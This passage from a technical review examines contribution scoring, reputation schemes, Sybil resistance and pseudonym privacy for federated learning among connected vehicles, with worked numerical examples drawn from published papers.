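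Zhang and Yu describe a fuller check called TrustFL, in which the car trains inside the secure area and the server verifies a random sample of the work. Each car has to declare which rounds it has completed before it learns which ones the server will check, so it can't train only for the checked rounds. If a car fakes 10 of 50 rounds and the server checks five at random, the chance of catching it is about 69%. TrustFL also makes each car use different training data in every round, so it can't send the same update twice.

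### Comparing updates with each other

Similarity scoring needs neither a test set nor special hardware. The server treats each update as a direction and compares directions with the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites. Suppose a model has two parameters and three cars send the updates (0.3, 0.4), (0.4, 0.3) and (−0.4, 0.3). The first two have a similarity of 0.96. The third scores 0 against the first and −0.28 against the second, so it is clearly unusual, but the server can't tell from these scores whether the driver was on an icy road or had falsified the labels.

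*FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) summarises two well-known defences that treat similarity between vehicles' updates in opposite ways. Krum adds up the distances between each update and the others and keeps the update with the smallest total. FoolsGold assumes that attackers resemble each other more than honest participants do, so it gives less weight to participants whose updates have been too alike over time. It works well against an attacker who controls many vehicles with one aim, but poorly against an attacker with only one vehicle. It may also penalise honest commuters whose updates are alike because they drive the same motorway every day.

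Another drawback of rewarding closeness to the average is that a participant whose data add nothing can earn a large reward just because its update agrees with everyone else's, as Cheng and colleagues point out. A free rider that resubmits the previous change to the shared model should also do well, since that change points in roughly the same direction as the other vehicles' new updates.

### When a valuable update looks like a bad one

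Contributions are harder to measure because cars drive different routes. Liu and Papadimitratos note that honest updates vary so much between places and times that general detectors can easily mistake poisoned ones for honest ones. Detectors can also mistake honest updates for poisoned ones, and the fleet then loses its rarest data. For example, if only one car drives a mountain road in winter, a detector may reject its update because it differs from the others.

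Cheng and colleagues measured how often methods make this second mistake. They designated some participants as holders of rare, valuable data and checked how often each method scored one of them above an ordinary honest participant. Guessing would give 50%. With 500 participants and a set of handwritten characters, Krum's rate was 32%. With the chest X-rays, the rate for trimmed mean, which discards extreme values before averaging, was 36%. Both methods therefore ranked the most useful participants below the ordinary ones more often than not. Sampled Shapley values reached 98% or more on the two tasks, and the faster grouped version did about as well.

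Those results depend on the server having a representative test set. The grouped method gives no credit to an update that points away from the direction that would improve the model on the test images, so the publisher needs some labelled pictures of ice before it can recognise that a car's update has helped the model handle ice. Collecting a few hundred pictures for testing is still much easier than collecting enough to train on.

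Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Shapley Value fair?*, question whether the Shapley value credits participants fairly. They studied "Mavericks", participants who hold nearly all the examples of one category. In simulations with one Maverick, its Shapley value started below the average and rose to about the average later in training. They consider this unfair because Mavericks held much more data than the others, and they judge fairness by whether credit matches a participant's share of the data. A publisher that pays for accuracy could reply that the early updates didn't help much. An update from a car with only icy images pushes the model towards seeing ice everywhere, and the model may have to learn the ordinary cases first.

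The effect on recruitment is a stronger objection. A server that favoured participants with high Shapley values rarely picked the Maverick early on, and needed about 100 rounds to reach an accuracy that Huang and colleagues' selection method reached almost immediately. Their method favours unusual participants early in training and picks them less often later, because including a Maverick in every round hurt accuracy in the long run. Participants must report their mix of categories for the method to work, and the study assumes they do so honestly.

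Another approach scores each category separately. *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2024) gives more weight to rare categories that the model handles badly. In a test with 50 participants and the MNIST digits, it rewarded the two Mavericks more than any of the compared methods did. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) estimates how much of each category a participant holds, and uses this to distinguish holders of rare data from free riders. A server that makes such estimates for road images also learns something about where each car has been.

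### Scoring by consensus

Some recent methods don't need a test set. Bouchiha and Blanc first blend each update with its nearest neighbours, giving more weight to neighbours with a good record. They then keep the blended updates that lie closest together and score each participant on whether its update was kept and how far it was from the rest. On traffic signs, this caught 96% of backdoor attackers, far more than the accuracy-based method, but it also rejected 23% of the honest participants. Across their three datasets, it rejected 22% to 26% of honest participants under backdoor attacks.

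Much of this probably comes from fixed quotas. With 20 participants and no attackers, Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates, rejected 35% of participants when set to keep 13 and half when set to keep ten. The new method rejected fewer in the same tests, 19% and 26%, but that is still a lot of honest participants. Dividing the data unevenly made little difference to these rates, but the experiments did not separately measure rejections of participants who were the only ones with data from a rare category.

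Witt and colleagues' payments for agreement don't need a test set either. In five variations on an MNIST task, these payments were closer on average to the exact Shapley values than those of the older correlated-agreement rule, and took far less computation. When the server compares updates instead of labels, the method assumes that each participant moves a parameter in the right direction more often than chance. That is reasonable for most cars but doubtful for one whose roads are unlike the others'.

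Liu and Papadimitratos designed their defence for road images. They simulated 100 vehicles training on real photographs, and 30 of the vehicles relabelled roads covered in water as dry. With ordinary averaging, the share of water images that one model recognised fell from 72% to 45%, and the share it labelled dry rose from 6% to 31%. Their server finds the two categories where the updates show the largest and most conflicting changes, here water and dry, and examines only the parameters that feed those two outputs. It then sorts the vehicles into two clusters and discards the tighter one, assuming that attackers with a common aim resemble each other. This kept performance about the same as without an attack. However, the server forms two clusters in every round, even if nobody is attacking, so honest vehicles depend on their record over many rounds to avoid exclusion.

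A hardware check can show that training took place without revealing the update, but it doesn't measure how useful the training was. The standard scoring methods need each vehicle's update in the clear. Leave-one-out removes one vehicle's update from the average, the Shapley value averages the updates of chosen groups, and similarity scoring compares individual updates. Secure aggregation shows the server only the total, and *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) calls this conflict a fundamental mismatch.

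## Turning past behaviour into a reputation score

A contribution score covers one vehicle in one task. Because this is weak evidence on its own, many designs also keep a reputation score that combines evidence from many tasks. *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) proposed a scheme for phones and vehicles that covers everything from recruitment to record-keeping.

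### From the joining request to the shared record

The scheme has five steps:

1. The publisher announces a task and the data it needs, including their type, amount and time range. A vehicle that wants to take part replies with its identity and a description of its data.
2. The publisher checks the reply and recruits candidates whose reputation scores are above a threshold. Each publisher can choose its own threshold.
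3. The publisher calculates those scores from its own experience with each vehicle and from the opinions of other publishers. This has to happen before it can finish step 2.
4. The recruited vehicles train the model. In each round, the publisher compares each vehicle's certified training time with its amount of data to find free riders, and looks for harmful updates with detectors such as RONI or FoolsGold. It records the round as good or bad for each vehicle, and pays according to data and behaviour.
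5. The publisher signs its updated opinions and sends them to a shared ledger, where other publishers can read them.

A publisher can find a vehicle's record only if the identity in the joining request links it to its earlier tasks.

The ledger is a consortium blockchain, a record that a fixed group of operators hold in identical copies and extend only when enough of them agree. Here the operators run roadside units and base stations. With the agreement method Kang and colleagues chose, the ledger stays correct as long as fewer than a third of these machines fail or cheat. The ledger has no single point of failure, and a publisher can't change an opinion later. But it also preserves unfair opinions and gives every publisher a history of each vehicle's activity.

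### From good and bad rounds to a score

Kang and colleagues use subjective logic, a method of reasoning with opinions that may be uncertain. A publisher's opinion of a vehicle has three parts that add up to 1: belief $b$, distrust $d$ and uncertainty $u$. If the publisher has recorded $\alpha$ good rounds and $\beta$ bad ones, then

$$b = (1-u)\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad d = (1-u)\,\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad T = b + \gamma u$$

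The uncertainty is the probability that a data packet sent between the vehicle and the publisher fails to arrive. The score is $T$, and the constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the uncertainty counts in the vehicle's favour.

Suppose a car has 8 good rounds and 2 bad ones, a fifth of its packets get lost, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Belief in the car is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, distrust is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and uncertainty is 0.2. The score is 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.74.

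With a perfect connection the same car would score 0.80, and with 40% packet loss it would score 0.68. The car behaves the same way in all three cases, so an owner in an area with poor coverage has a lower score for that reason alone. *Emerging Blockchain and Reputation Management in Federated Learning* (Mun, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists poor wireless connectivity among the reasons why vehicles unintentionally send low-quality updates. The publisher may therefore record bad rounds as well, which would lower the car's score further.

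A poor link can raise the score of a car that behaves badly. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, packet loss pulls every score towards 0.5. A car with 3 good rounds out of 10 scores 0.30 on a perfect link and 0.38 with 40% loss, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.35. An attacker could therefore raise a low score by dropping packets on purpose.

The formula also ignores how many rounds the publisher has observed. At 20% packet loss, a car with one good round and no bad ones scores 0.90, and so does a car with 100 good rounds and no bad ones. A common remedy is to start every car with one imaginary good round and one imaginary bad one. The share of good rounds is then 0.67 for the car with one round and 0.99 for the car with 100.

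### Which rounds count most

Kang and colleagues adjust the counts for recency, effect and frequency. The formulas come from an earlier paper by the same group. Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Secure Blockchain-enabled Internet of Vehicles*, had vehicles rate roadside units, but the calculation is the same:

$$\alpha = \theta\,(\zeta\,\alpha_{\text{recent}} + \sigma\,\alpha_{\text{past}}), \qquad \beta = \tau\,(\zeta\,\beta_{\text{recent}} + \sigma\,\beta_{\text{past}})$$

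Recent events, such as those of the last three days, get a weight $\zeta$ that is larger than the weight $\sigma$ of older events. Bad events get a weight $\tau$ that is larger than the weight $\theta$ of good events. Each pair of weights adds up to 1.

With weights of 0.6 for recent and bad events and 0.4 for past and good ones, the score of the earlier car with 8 good and 2 bad rounds falls from 0.74 to 0.64 if both bad rounds are among the five most recent. It falls only to 0.72 if both are among the five older ones.

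The text of the 2019 paper gives good events the higher weight, which contradicts the 2018 paper. This is probably a mistake, because the 2019 paper's simulation uses the 2018 weights. Implementing the scheme with the weights swapped would give the car with two recent bad rounds a score of 0.76, higher than it would get without any weighting.

Frequency is the number of times a publisher has worked with a vehicle, divided by the average number of times it has worked with other vehicles. If a publisher has worked with one vehicle six times and with others four times on average, the frequency is 1.5. In the 2018 formulas, frequency determines how much the publisher's opinion counts when others use it.

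### Adding other publishers' opinions

A publisher first averages the other publishers' opinions, weighted by frequency. Suppose one publisher has a belief of 0.5, a distrust of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.2, with a weight of 1.5. Another has 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, with a weight of 0.5. The weighted average is a belief of 0.45, a distrust of 0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.25.

The publisher then combines this average, with subscript 2, with its own opinion, with subscript 1:

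$$b = \frac{b_1 u_2 + b_2 u_1}{u_1 + u_2 - u_1 u_2}, \qquad u = \frac{u_1 u_2}{u_1 + u_2 - u_1 u_2}$$

Each belief is multiplied by the uncertainty of the other opinion, so the more certain opinion has more influence.

| Opinion | Belief | Distrust | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher's own | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Average of the others | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
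| Combined | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

Kang and colleagues keep the publisher's own opinion in the calculation to protect the publisher from others who collude. The protection is limited because a dishonest publisher can claim to be certain. Suppose three other publishers share the first publisher's opinion of the car and have equal weights, giving a combined score of 0.77. If one of them instead reports complete distrust and no uncertainty, the score falls to 0.60. It falls to 0.36 if two do this and to 0 if all three do, even though the first publisher's own experience with the car was good.

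The defence therefore depends on most raters being honest. The 2018 paper assumes that attackers lack the resources to compromise most vehicles, which is plausible when thousands of cars rate a roadside unit. When publishers rate cars, the raters may be only a few manufacturers and road authorities, and one of them might want to keep good cars away from a competitor. The 2019 scheme assumes that publishers are honest.

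### The test on handwritten digits

Kang and colleagues tested the 2019 scheme on MNIST with ten simulated participants. None of them were vehicles, and the test used no driving data. Four had good data, four had images of only some of the ten digits, and two were attackers who changed their image labels.

Accuracy was 76.12% when the attackers changed 90% of their labels and each of the four poor datasets was about as unbalanced as one with only two digits. That was 7.7% lower than with one attacker. These figures measure the damage attackers can do, not how well reputation prevents it.

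Kang and colleagues then excluded participants whose scores were below a threshold, and accuracy rose as they raised the threshold. They compared three ways to calculate the score: the weighted version, subjective logic without the weights, and a simpler rule based on good rounds minus bad ones. The simpler rule gave better accuracy than the weighted version at low thresholds, but the two were equally accurate above 0.35, and all three were above 0.45. Kang and colleagues defend the weighted version as fairer to good participants who make occasional mistakes, but they don't report how many honest participants each rule excluded.

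### Building trust and then betraying it

A participant can also earn a good score to misuse it later. In another simulation, one participant started with a score of 0.5, behaved well for six tasks, and then trained on poisoned or poor data 80% of the time. Its score fell under all three rules. The weighted version reacted fastest at first, but the simpler rule overtook it after 12 rounds.

The longer a car's good history, the more bad rounds it takes to lower its reputation. Suppose a car loses 20% of its packets and has only good rounds before turning bad in every round. Without weights, a car with 6 good rounds needs 8 bad ones to fall below a threshold of 0.45, and a car with 60 needs 78. With the example weights, if all the good rounds count as past and all the bad ones as recent, the numbers fall to 4 and 35, so a car that publishers have learned to trust can still send many harmful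 updates.

An attacker can also misbehave rarely enough to stay recruited. A car that sends a bad update in one of every five rounds keeps a score of 0.74 indefinitely without the weights, and about 0.68 with them.

Bouchiha and Blanc make trust slower to gain than to lose. A participant keeps most of its old score after a good task and less after a bad one. If the shares are 90% and 50%, a participant at 0.80 rises to 0.81 after earning 0.90 on a task, but falls to 0.45 after earning 0.10. This limits betrayal, but it also harshly penalizes an honest car that a detector flags by mistake.

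All of these rules depend on the publisher detecting bad rounds. Bouchiha and Blanc simulated how scores would develop given the error rates of several detectors. With traffic-sign images divided unevenly among participants, honest participants averaged 0.81 and attackers 0.09 under their own detector. Attackers averaged 0.39 under the accuracy-based AutoDFL and 0.76 under DeepSight, which caught none of them. A score of 0.76 would get them recruited at most thresholds.

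Bouchiha and Blanc also tested backdoor attacks that began at round 0, 30 or 60 of 100. Multi-Krum caught at least 98% of the attackers in each case, but it rejected 7%, 18% and 26% of honest updates respectively. They conclude that attackers who wait blend in better. A simpler explanation is that Multi-Krum had to reject seven of the 20 updates in every round, which meant seven honest ones before the attack and only about one afterwards. Over 100 rounds, this gives exactly the reported rates. A reputation score based on such a filter would penalise honest cars most when nobody was attacking.

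Reputation deters cheating only if the owner expects to need it later. In the earlier contract example, the owner of a good vehicle gained 50 cents on a large job, after €2 of training costs. An owner who skips the training saves the €2 if the publisher notices only after paying. Exclusion then costs the owner 50 cents for every later job, so cheating pays for anyone who expects fewer than four more, such as an owner about to sell the car.

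### Later schemes for vehicles

*Reputation-Driven Asynchronous Federated Learning for Enhanced Trajectory Prediction with Blockchain* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2024) applies subjective logic to models that predict where surrounding vehicles will go next. Vehicles rate each other, and the scheme also considers how similar their speeds, positions and directions are. A reinforcement-learning program sorts the vehicles into high-reputation and low-reputation groups, and the server gives the high-reputation group priority when it combines the models.

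Tests of the scheme used recorded traffic from two American highways (the NGSIM dataset) and from city streets at rush hour (ApolloScape). On the city data, the average prediction error was 1.11, compared with 1.25 for GRIP, an older method, and 0.99 for the best method in the comparison. On the highway data, it was 0.98, compared with 1.61 for GRIP and 0.37 for the best method. Giving priority to the low-reputation group made predictions worse, which is some evidence that the scores carry useful information. The scheme records each vehicle's ID on the blockchain with a summary of its data, including its trajectories, which seriously weakens privacy.

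*Federated Learning and Reputation-Based Node Selection Scheme for Internet of Vehicles* (Su, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calculates a vehicle's score from the share of its interactions that were good, how much its updates reduced the model's error, and how recent those events were. Old events lose weight exponentially, so if a car stays parked for long enough, its past record stops counting, whether good or bad. The threshold is a fraction of the highest score in the group. For example, if the fraction is 0.5 and the top score is 0.9, the threshold is 0.45.

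Su and colleagues simulated 50 to 100 vehicles with HighD, a set of vehicle movements recorded on German motorways. The reputation scores of vehicles that sent some false messages settled after about 100 communications, and vehicles whose messages were at least half false lost reputation faster. Most of the other results concern message delivery and delay, so they don't show whether choosing vehicles by reputation produces a better model. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme suits only a limited number of vehicles.

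*Hierarchical Federated Transfer Learning in Digital Twin-Based Vehicular Networks* (Zia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler running total. In each period, a vehicle gains points for data quality and loses points if the system detects malicious behaviour. The quality score covers the completeness and format of the data, cooperation between sensors, recorded events such as traffic incidents, the vehicle's mechanical health and how safely it drives.

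Each vehicle calculates its own quality score, so a dishonest owner can report a high one. The reputation formula also has no upper limit. If a car gains one point per honest round and loses ten for a detected attack, one detected attack after 200 honest rounds lowers its reputation by only 5%. Its reputation would still be 190 times that of a car that joined one round ago.

### Using the score for selection and pay

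A threshold is the simplest way to use a reputation score, but a publisher also cares about speed and computing power. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), a design that isn't specific to vehicles, ranks candidates by a weighted sum of hardware (40%), reputation (30%), spare capacity (20%) and network delay (10%). A machine with a reputation of 0 but ideal hardware, no other work and no delay scores 0.70. It ranks above a machine with a perfect reputation that is halfway along each of the other scales, which scores 0.65. Requiring a minimum reputation would exclude the first machine.

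OpenCLAW-Nexus also uses reputation when averaging the updates, multiplying each participant's data count by its reputation. In the earlier example with 600, 300 and 100 images, suppose A and B each have a reputation of 0.9 and C has 0.3. C's share of the average falls from 10% to about 3.6%, and the new parameter is 0.55 instead of 0.57. This reduces the damage from a suspect car without excluding it.

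Reputation can affect pay in several ways:

- Zia and colleagues pay each vehicle a fixed amount per point of reputation. With a running total, a long-serving car earns far more than a newcomer for the same work.
- Su and colleagues use reputation to weight a version of the Shapley value, so pay depends on both the current contribution and past behaviour.
- In their 2018 scheme, Kang and colleagues use reputation as the type in a menu of contracts. The menu is for the roadside units that check new entries in the ledger, and those with better reputations choose faster work for higher pay.

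Kang's group later designed reputation-based contracts for training. Wang and Zhao (2025) object in *Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow* that these contracts reward participants for the computing power they supply, which is only part of what they contribute.

### Newcomers and thresholds

A new car has no record, so the designer has to choose a starting score. Kang and colleagues start everyone at 0.5, as do Bouchiha and Blanc. At that score, newcomers can be recruited if the threshold is 0.45 but not if it is 0.6. With the higher threshold, they can never earn the record that would raise their score.

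*VARS-FL* (2026), a method for networks of small connected devices, picks participants at random in the first rounds, then fills most places by reputation and the rest at random. Newcomers depend on the random places because the reputation score favours devices that have joined many rounds. The score is the average quality of a device's last five updates multiplied by the logarithm of one plus the number of rounds it has joined. A device that has joined ten rounds with an average quality of 0.3 outranks one that has joined a single round with a quality of 0.8.

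No single threshold is correct in general, because scores depend on the detector used. In the traffic-sign simulation, honest participants averaged 0.81 with Bouchiha and Blanc's detector and 0.65 with SSMTD, which rejects more honest updates. A threshold of 0.7 would suit Bouchiha and Blanc's detector but exclude the typical honest participant under SSMTD. Kang and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold to the mean and spread of the candidates' scores, but leave the best way to do so as an open problem. A cut-off one standard deviation below the mean, for example, would exclude roughly a sixth of a fleet with normally distributed scores, even if every car were honest.

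A low threshold admits more newcomers and more attackers. It also gives owners more reason to re-register a car under a new identity, if they can, because a score that had fallen to 0.2 would return to 0.5.

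## Why rewards need a lasting identity and vehicles avoid one

An owner can re-register a car to drop its bad record, which is called whitewashing, or register one car several times at once and take part as several cars, which is called a Sybil attack. Both are easy when new identities are readily available, so a scheme that pays for results or keeps scores works only if identities are scarce and hard to replace. Vehicle radio systems, however, deliberately give each car many replaceable identities so that strangers can't follow it.

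### Registering one car several times

Suppose two cars have interchangeable images. Either car alone improves the model by 60 points, and the other then adds nothing. The Shapley value, which averages a car's gain over every order of joining, gives each car 30. If one owner registers a copy of their car, there are three participants with interchangeable data and each gets 20, so that owner collects 40 and the other owner's share falls to 20. With five registrations, the cheating owner would collect 50 and the other 10. The publisher still pays for 60 points in total, so its accounts look normal.

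Auctions have the same weakness, because the proof that honest bids are best assumes one bid per owner. In the earlier example, the publisher needed two cars, three owners had costs of €2, €3 and €5, and each winner received €5. The owner with a cost of €2 could register twice and bid €2 and €2.50. Both bids would win, the lowest losing bid would be €3, and the owner would collect €6 for training one car. The owner would gain €4 instead of €3, and the publisher would get data from one car instead of two.

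False identities also undermine the defences against harmful updates. Liu and Papadimitratos assume that attackers control fewer than half of the vehicles in a task. In their simulation, 30 of 100 vehicles were attackers. If each attacker had registered three times, they would have held 90 of 160 places, or 56%.

A server can't reliably detect the copies by itself. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, proves that without a central authority, one participant can pose as several except under unrealistic conditions. The only direct way for two machines to show that they are distinct is to do something that one machine couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time it takes to solve one. This runs into three problems:

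- The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest car. An owner whose machine has 20 times that car's computing power can solve 20 puzzles in the time allowed and pass as 20 cars.
- The server has to test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise one machine can pass the test and then take it again under another name. Cars join and leave all day, so a simultaneous test isn't practical.
- Letting accepted participants vouch for new ones doesn't help. If ten vouchers are enough, an attacker who gets ten false identities accepted can use them to admit any number of others.

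Douceur concludes that someone has to certify identities, though the authority can be implicit, such as a company that builds a secret key into each device. Cars are easier to certify than most online participants because they are expensive, manufacturers number them and governments register them. A certification authority can therefore issue one long-term credential per car.

### Dropping a bad record

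A car with 2 good rounds and 8 bad ones that loses a fifth of its packets scores 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.26 under the subjective-logic formula, with half of the uncertainty counting in its favour. A newcomer starts at 0.5, so a publisher with a threshold of 0.45 rejects the car under its old identity and recruits it under a new one. The car would need six good rounds in a row to reach 0.5 under its old identity, and it can't complete them while publishers exclude it.

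Lowering the starting score reduces the temptation to re-register but harms honest newcomers. With the same packet loss, the lowest possible score is 0.1. Any higher starting score gives some cars a reason to re-register, but starting at 0.1 gives a new car the same score as one that has cheated in every round.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, show that this dilemma is general. In their model, players meet at random in each period and can cooperate or defect, which means taking advantage of the other player. Two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn nothing, and a lone defector earns 2 while the other player loses 1. Everyone can see the past actions taken under each identifier.

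If identifiers are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who misbehaved in the previous period. If players can replace identifiers freely, someone can cheat, take a new name and return as a newcomer. Cooperation then survives only if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment until they have a good record. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does much better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes. If a share $\alpha$ of the players leaves in each period and new players replace them, the best average payoff per period falls from 1 to

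$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

When a tenth of the players leave in each period, this is about 0.95. The average loss is small, but it comes from treating newcomers badly.

In federated learning, a publisher could collect dues from newcomers by paying them less for their first few tasks. Friedman and Resnick find that dues paid by newcomers to established players waste less than starting newcomers with low stakes. By the same logic, full-sized jobs at reduced pay are probably better than small jobs, because the fleet still gets the training.

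Another option is to charge a fee for each new identity. In the contract example, the owner of a good vehicle earned €2.50 for a large job that cost €2 to do. An owner who skips the training and re-registers after each job keeps the whole €2.50. A fee of €2.50 would remove that profit, but an honest owner, who gains 50 cents per job, would need five jobs to earn it back. Friedman and Resnick note that a fee large enough to deter wealthy cheats also keeps out poorer honest participants.

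Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that online accountability usually fails because people can discard their identities, not because they are anonymous. They propose giving each person only one pseudonym, which hides their name. If each car had one such pseudonym, a publisher could hold the car accountable for its record without knowing who owns it.

### What each mechanism needs from an identity

The word "identity" combines four properties that a designer can provide separately:

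- **Being one vehicle.** Each car has a single place in the system and can't get another.
- **Being linkable over time.** An observer can tell that two messages or updates came from the same car.
- **Being traceable by an authority.** A designated body can connect a pseudonym to a long-term credential.
- **Being named.** Someone knows the number plate or the owner.

The mechanisms covered so far need different combinations of these:

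| Mechanism | One vehicle | Linkable | Traceable | Named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution score | Yes | Within a task | No | No |
| Payment | Yes | From the task to the payment | No | Only to whoever transfers the money |
| Reputation score | Yes | Across tasks | No | No |
| Revocation | Yes | From the ban onwards | Yes | No |
| Compensation for harm | Yes | For the disputed updates | Yes | To a court or insurer |

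Contribution scoring needs the least identity information. The server has to verify that 20 updates came from 20 different cars and credit each car for all its rounds. Once it has paid for the task, it can discard the identifiers. Payments usually go to a bank account, but a bank or payment company can make the transfer without giving the server the owner's name.

A reputation score summarises a car's past behaviour, so it needs some link between the car's tasks. The usual link is an identity that every publisher can recognise, but this reveals more than the score requires. A publisher deciding whether to recruit a car needs to know only that its score is above the threshold and that it hasn't abandoned an identity with a worse record. Cryptographic methods can prove both without revealing the list of tasks, though they have drawbacks.

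Revocation requires traceability. If a car repeatedly sends poisoned updates, the authority has to stop it from returning under its next pseudonym, so someone must be able to link the offending pseudonym to the credential behind it. The ban doesn't require a name, but a court can ask for names when people seek compensation, for instance after a poisoned model has caused a crash.

To support reputation, Friedman and Resnick propose that a trusted intermediary give each person one identifier per "arena", unrelated to the person's real name, and never issue a second for the same arena. If each task publisher were a separate arena, a car would have a stable record with each publisher, and publishers couldn't compare their records. However, a car banned by one publisher could then start with a clean record at the next. A single arena for all publishers would prevent this, but it would also let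 them combine everything they know about the car.

### How a car gets its pseudonyms

Connected cars can broadcast their position, speed and direction several times a second so that nearby cars can avoid collisions. Any receiver has to be able to read the messages, so the cars don't encrypt them, but each car signs its messages to prevent forgery. If a car always signed with the same certificate, anyone with a receiver could follow it. Vehicles therefore use a special system of certificates, which works as follows in its European version:

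1. **Enrolment.** The manufacturer registers the car with an enrolment authority, which checks that it is a genuine device of an approved type.
2. **Long-term certificate.** The authority issues a certificate that the car keeps for a long period. The car uses it only with the authorities and never shows it to other vehicles.
3. **Pseudonyms.** The car asks a separate authority for a batch of short-lived certificates. It encrypts the proof of its enrolment so that only the enrolment authority can read it. The issuing authority forwards the proof and learns only whether the car is entitled to certificates. One authority therefore knows the car without its pseudonyms, and the other knows the pseudonyms without the car.
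4. **Driving.** The car signs its messages under its current pseudonym. Receivers check that a recognised authority issued the certificate, which contains no name or number plate.
5. **Change.** After a while the car switches to another pseudonym. It has to change its network address and other identifiers at the same moment, because any that stayed the same would connect the old pseudonym to the new one.
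6. **Revocation.** If a car misbehaves, the two authorities can combine their records to find its long-term certificate. The enrolment authority then refuses to approve new pseudonyms, and the old ones expire.

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the American design, which revokes cars more directly. Each pseudonym contains a value derived from two secret seeds, each held by a separate organisation. To ban a car, the system publishes its current seeds. Every receiver can then recognise the car's present and future pseudonyms, but not those from before the ban. The public can therefore link a car's pseudonyms only if the car misbehaves.

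The number of certificates a car has limits how much privacy it gains by changing them. The American design gives a car about 20 a week. If the car switched every five minutes, it would use them all in about 100 minutes of driving and then have to reuse them. Someone who recorded the same certificate outside a house on Monday and outside a clinic on Thursday would know that the same car had been at both.

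The European Commission's certificate policy allows a car up to 100 valid pseudonyms at a time, so an owner who controlled the car's software could join a training task 100 times without forging anything. In the example with two interchangeable cars, that owner would collect more than 59 of the 60 points. A server that accepts pseudonyms therefore needs some guarantee that each car joins a task only once. Ordinary pseudonyms can't provide it, because they are designed to hide which of them belong to the same car.

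In the design by Liu and Papadimitratos, cars connect to the training server under pseudonyms. The server counts how often it has flagged each car as malicious and stops selecting any car whose count passes a limit. To keep this count, the server has to recognise a car in later rounds even if its pseudonym has changed. This weakens the unlinkability that pseudonyms provide on the road, though only the server, which Liu and Papadimitratos assume to be trusted, learns which pseudonyms belong to the same car.

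### How well trackers follow a car anyway

A listener can link a car's old pseudonym to its new one by following the car's movement. A car that drives at 50 kilometres an hour and broadcasts ten times a second moves 1.4 metres between messages. If one pseudonym stops and another appears 1.4 metres further on, at the same speed and in the same lane, the listener can easily tell that both belong to the same car.

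Wiedersheim, Ma and colleagues concluded in *Privacy in Inter-Vehicular Networks* (2010) that an eavesdropper who hears all radio traffic in an area could reconstruct long traces for most of the vehicles there. Covering a whole city would require many receivers, but a road operator or a network of roadside units might come close to that coverage.

Two common ways to make a car's old and new pseudonyms harder to link are to stop broadcasting briefly and to change pseudonyms among many other cars. A car that stops broadcasting for five seconds at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 70 metres, and by then other cars may be equally plausible matches. Liu and Papadimitratos mention mix zones, areas where many cars change pseudonyms together. Neither method helps much on an empty road at night, and a car that stops broadcasting also stops sending the messages used for collision warnings.

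An operator with a few receivers can't follow a car continuously but can still record where its certificates reappear. A training server can also log when a car connects, its network address and how many images it reports. If a car reports 613 images in every round, that count alone may be enough to link the rounds. The updates themselves can also help link rounds to the same car, even after it changes certificates.

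Once the observations can be linked, finding a name often takes little more work. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied 15 months of phone locations for 1.5 million people. Four points, accurate to the hour and to the area around a phone mast, were enough to single out 95% of them. Someone who already knows four places a person has been, and when, can therefore usually find that person's whole record. If a car is parked at the same house every night, its owner is even easier to identify.

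### How a reputation record joins the pseudonyms up again

A car might use a different pseudonym for each of ten tasks and leave no radio trace that connects them. But if it must show the same reputation identity each time, anyone who can read the reputation record can link all ten tasks, even if the car changes certificates on the road.

The record can reveal where and when a car has been, as well as its score. In the scheme by Kang and colleagues, a car has to describe its data when it asks to join a task. If a city recruits cars with images of a flooded district from a particular evening, any car that takes part reveals that it was there. Ten such tasks give ten approximate places and times, which may be more than enough to single out the car.

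Kang and colleagues' ledger is open-access as well as permanent, which has three drawbacks for privacy:

- More people can read the record. A publisher sees only its own tasks, but a reader of the ledger can see which publishers have rated the same car and when.
- Exposure can reach far into the past. A pseudonym may expire after a week, but if anyone connects the reputation identity to a name five years later, the old entries acquire that name too.
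- The owner can't escape by starting again. A design that prevents whitewashing also prevents an honest owner from leaving behind an identity that someone has exposed.

If reputation belongs to the car, a buyer of a used car inherits the seller's score and, if the record is readable, a history of the seller's movements. If it belongs to the owner, the record follows that person from car to car, which makes it even easier to link to a name.

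Designers can limit the damage without new cryptography by having publishers store one current score instead of a list of events, round the score, update it in batches and delete old opinions. Each step loses something useful. For example, Kang and colleagues weight recent rounds more heavily, and a publisher that keeps only one score with no dates can't repeat that calculation or check another publisher's opinion. Rounding scores to the nearest tenth would make it harder to recognise a car by an unusual score such as 0.6137, and would still allow a threshold of 0.45.

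### The manufacturer already knows the car

A sceptic could object that hiding a car's identity from the training server achieves little because the manufacturer already knows it. The manufacturer built the car, installed its software and often runs its internet connection. It may also know the owner from a phone app and the car's location from its navigation system.

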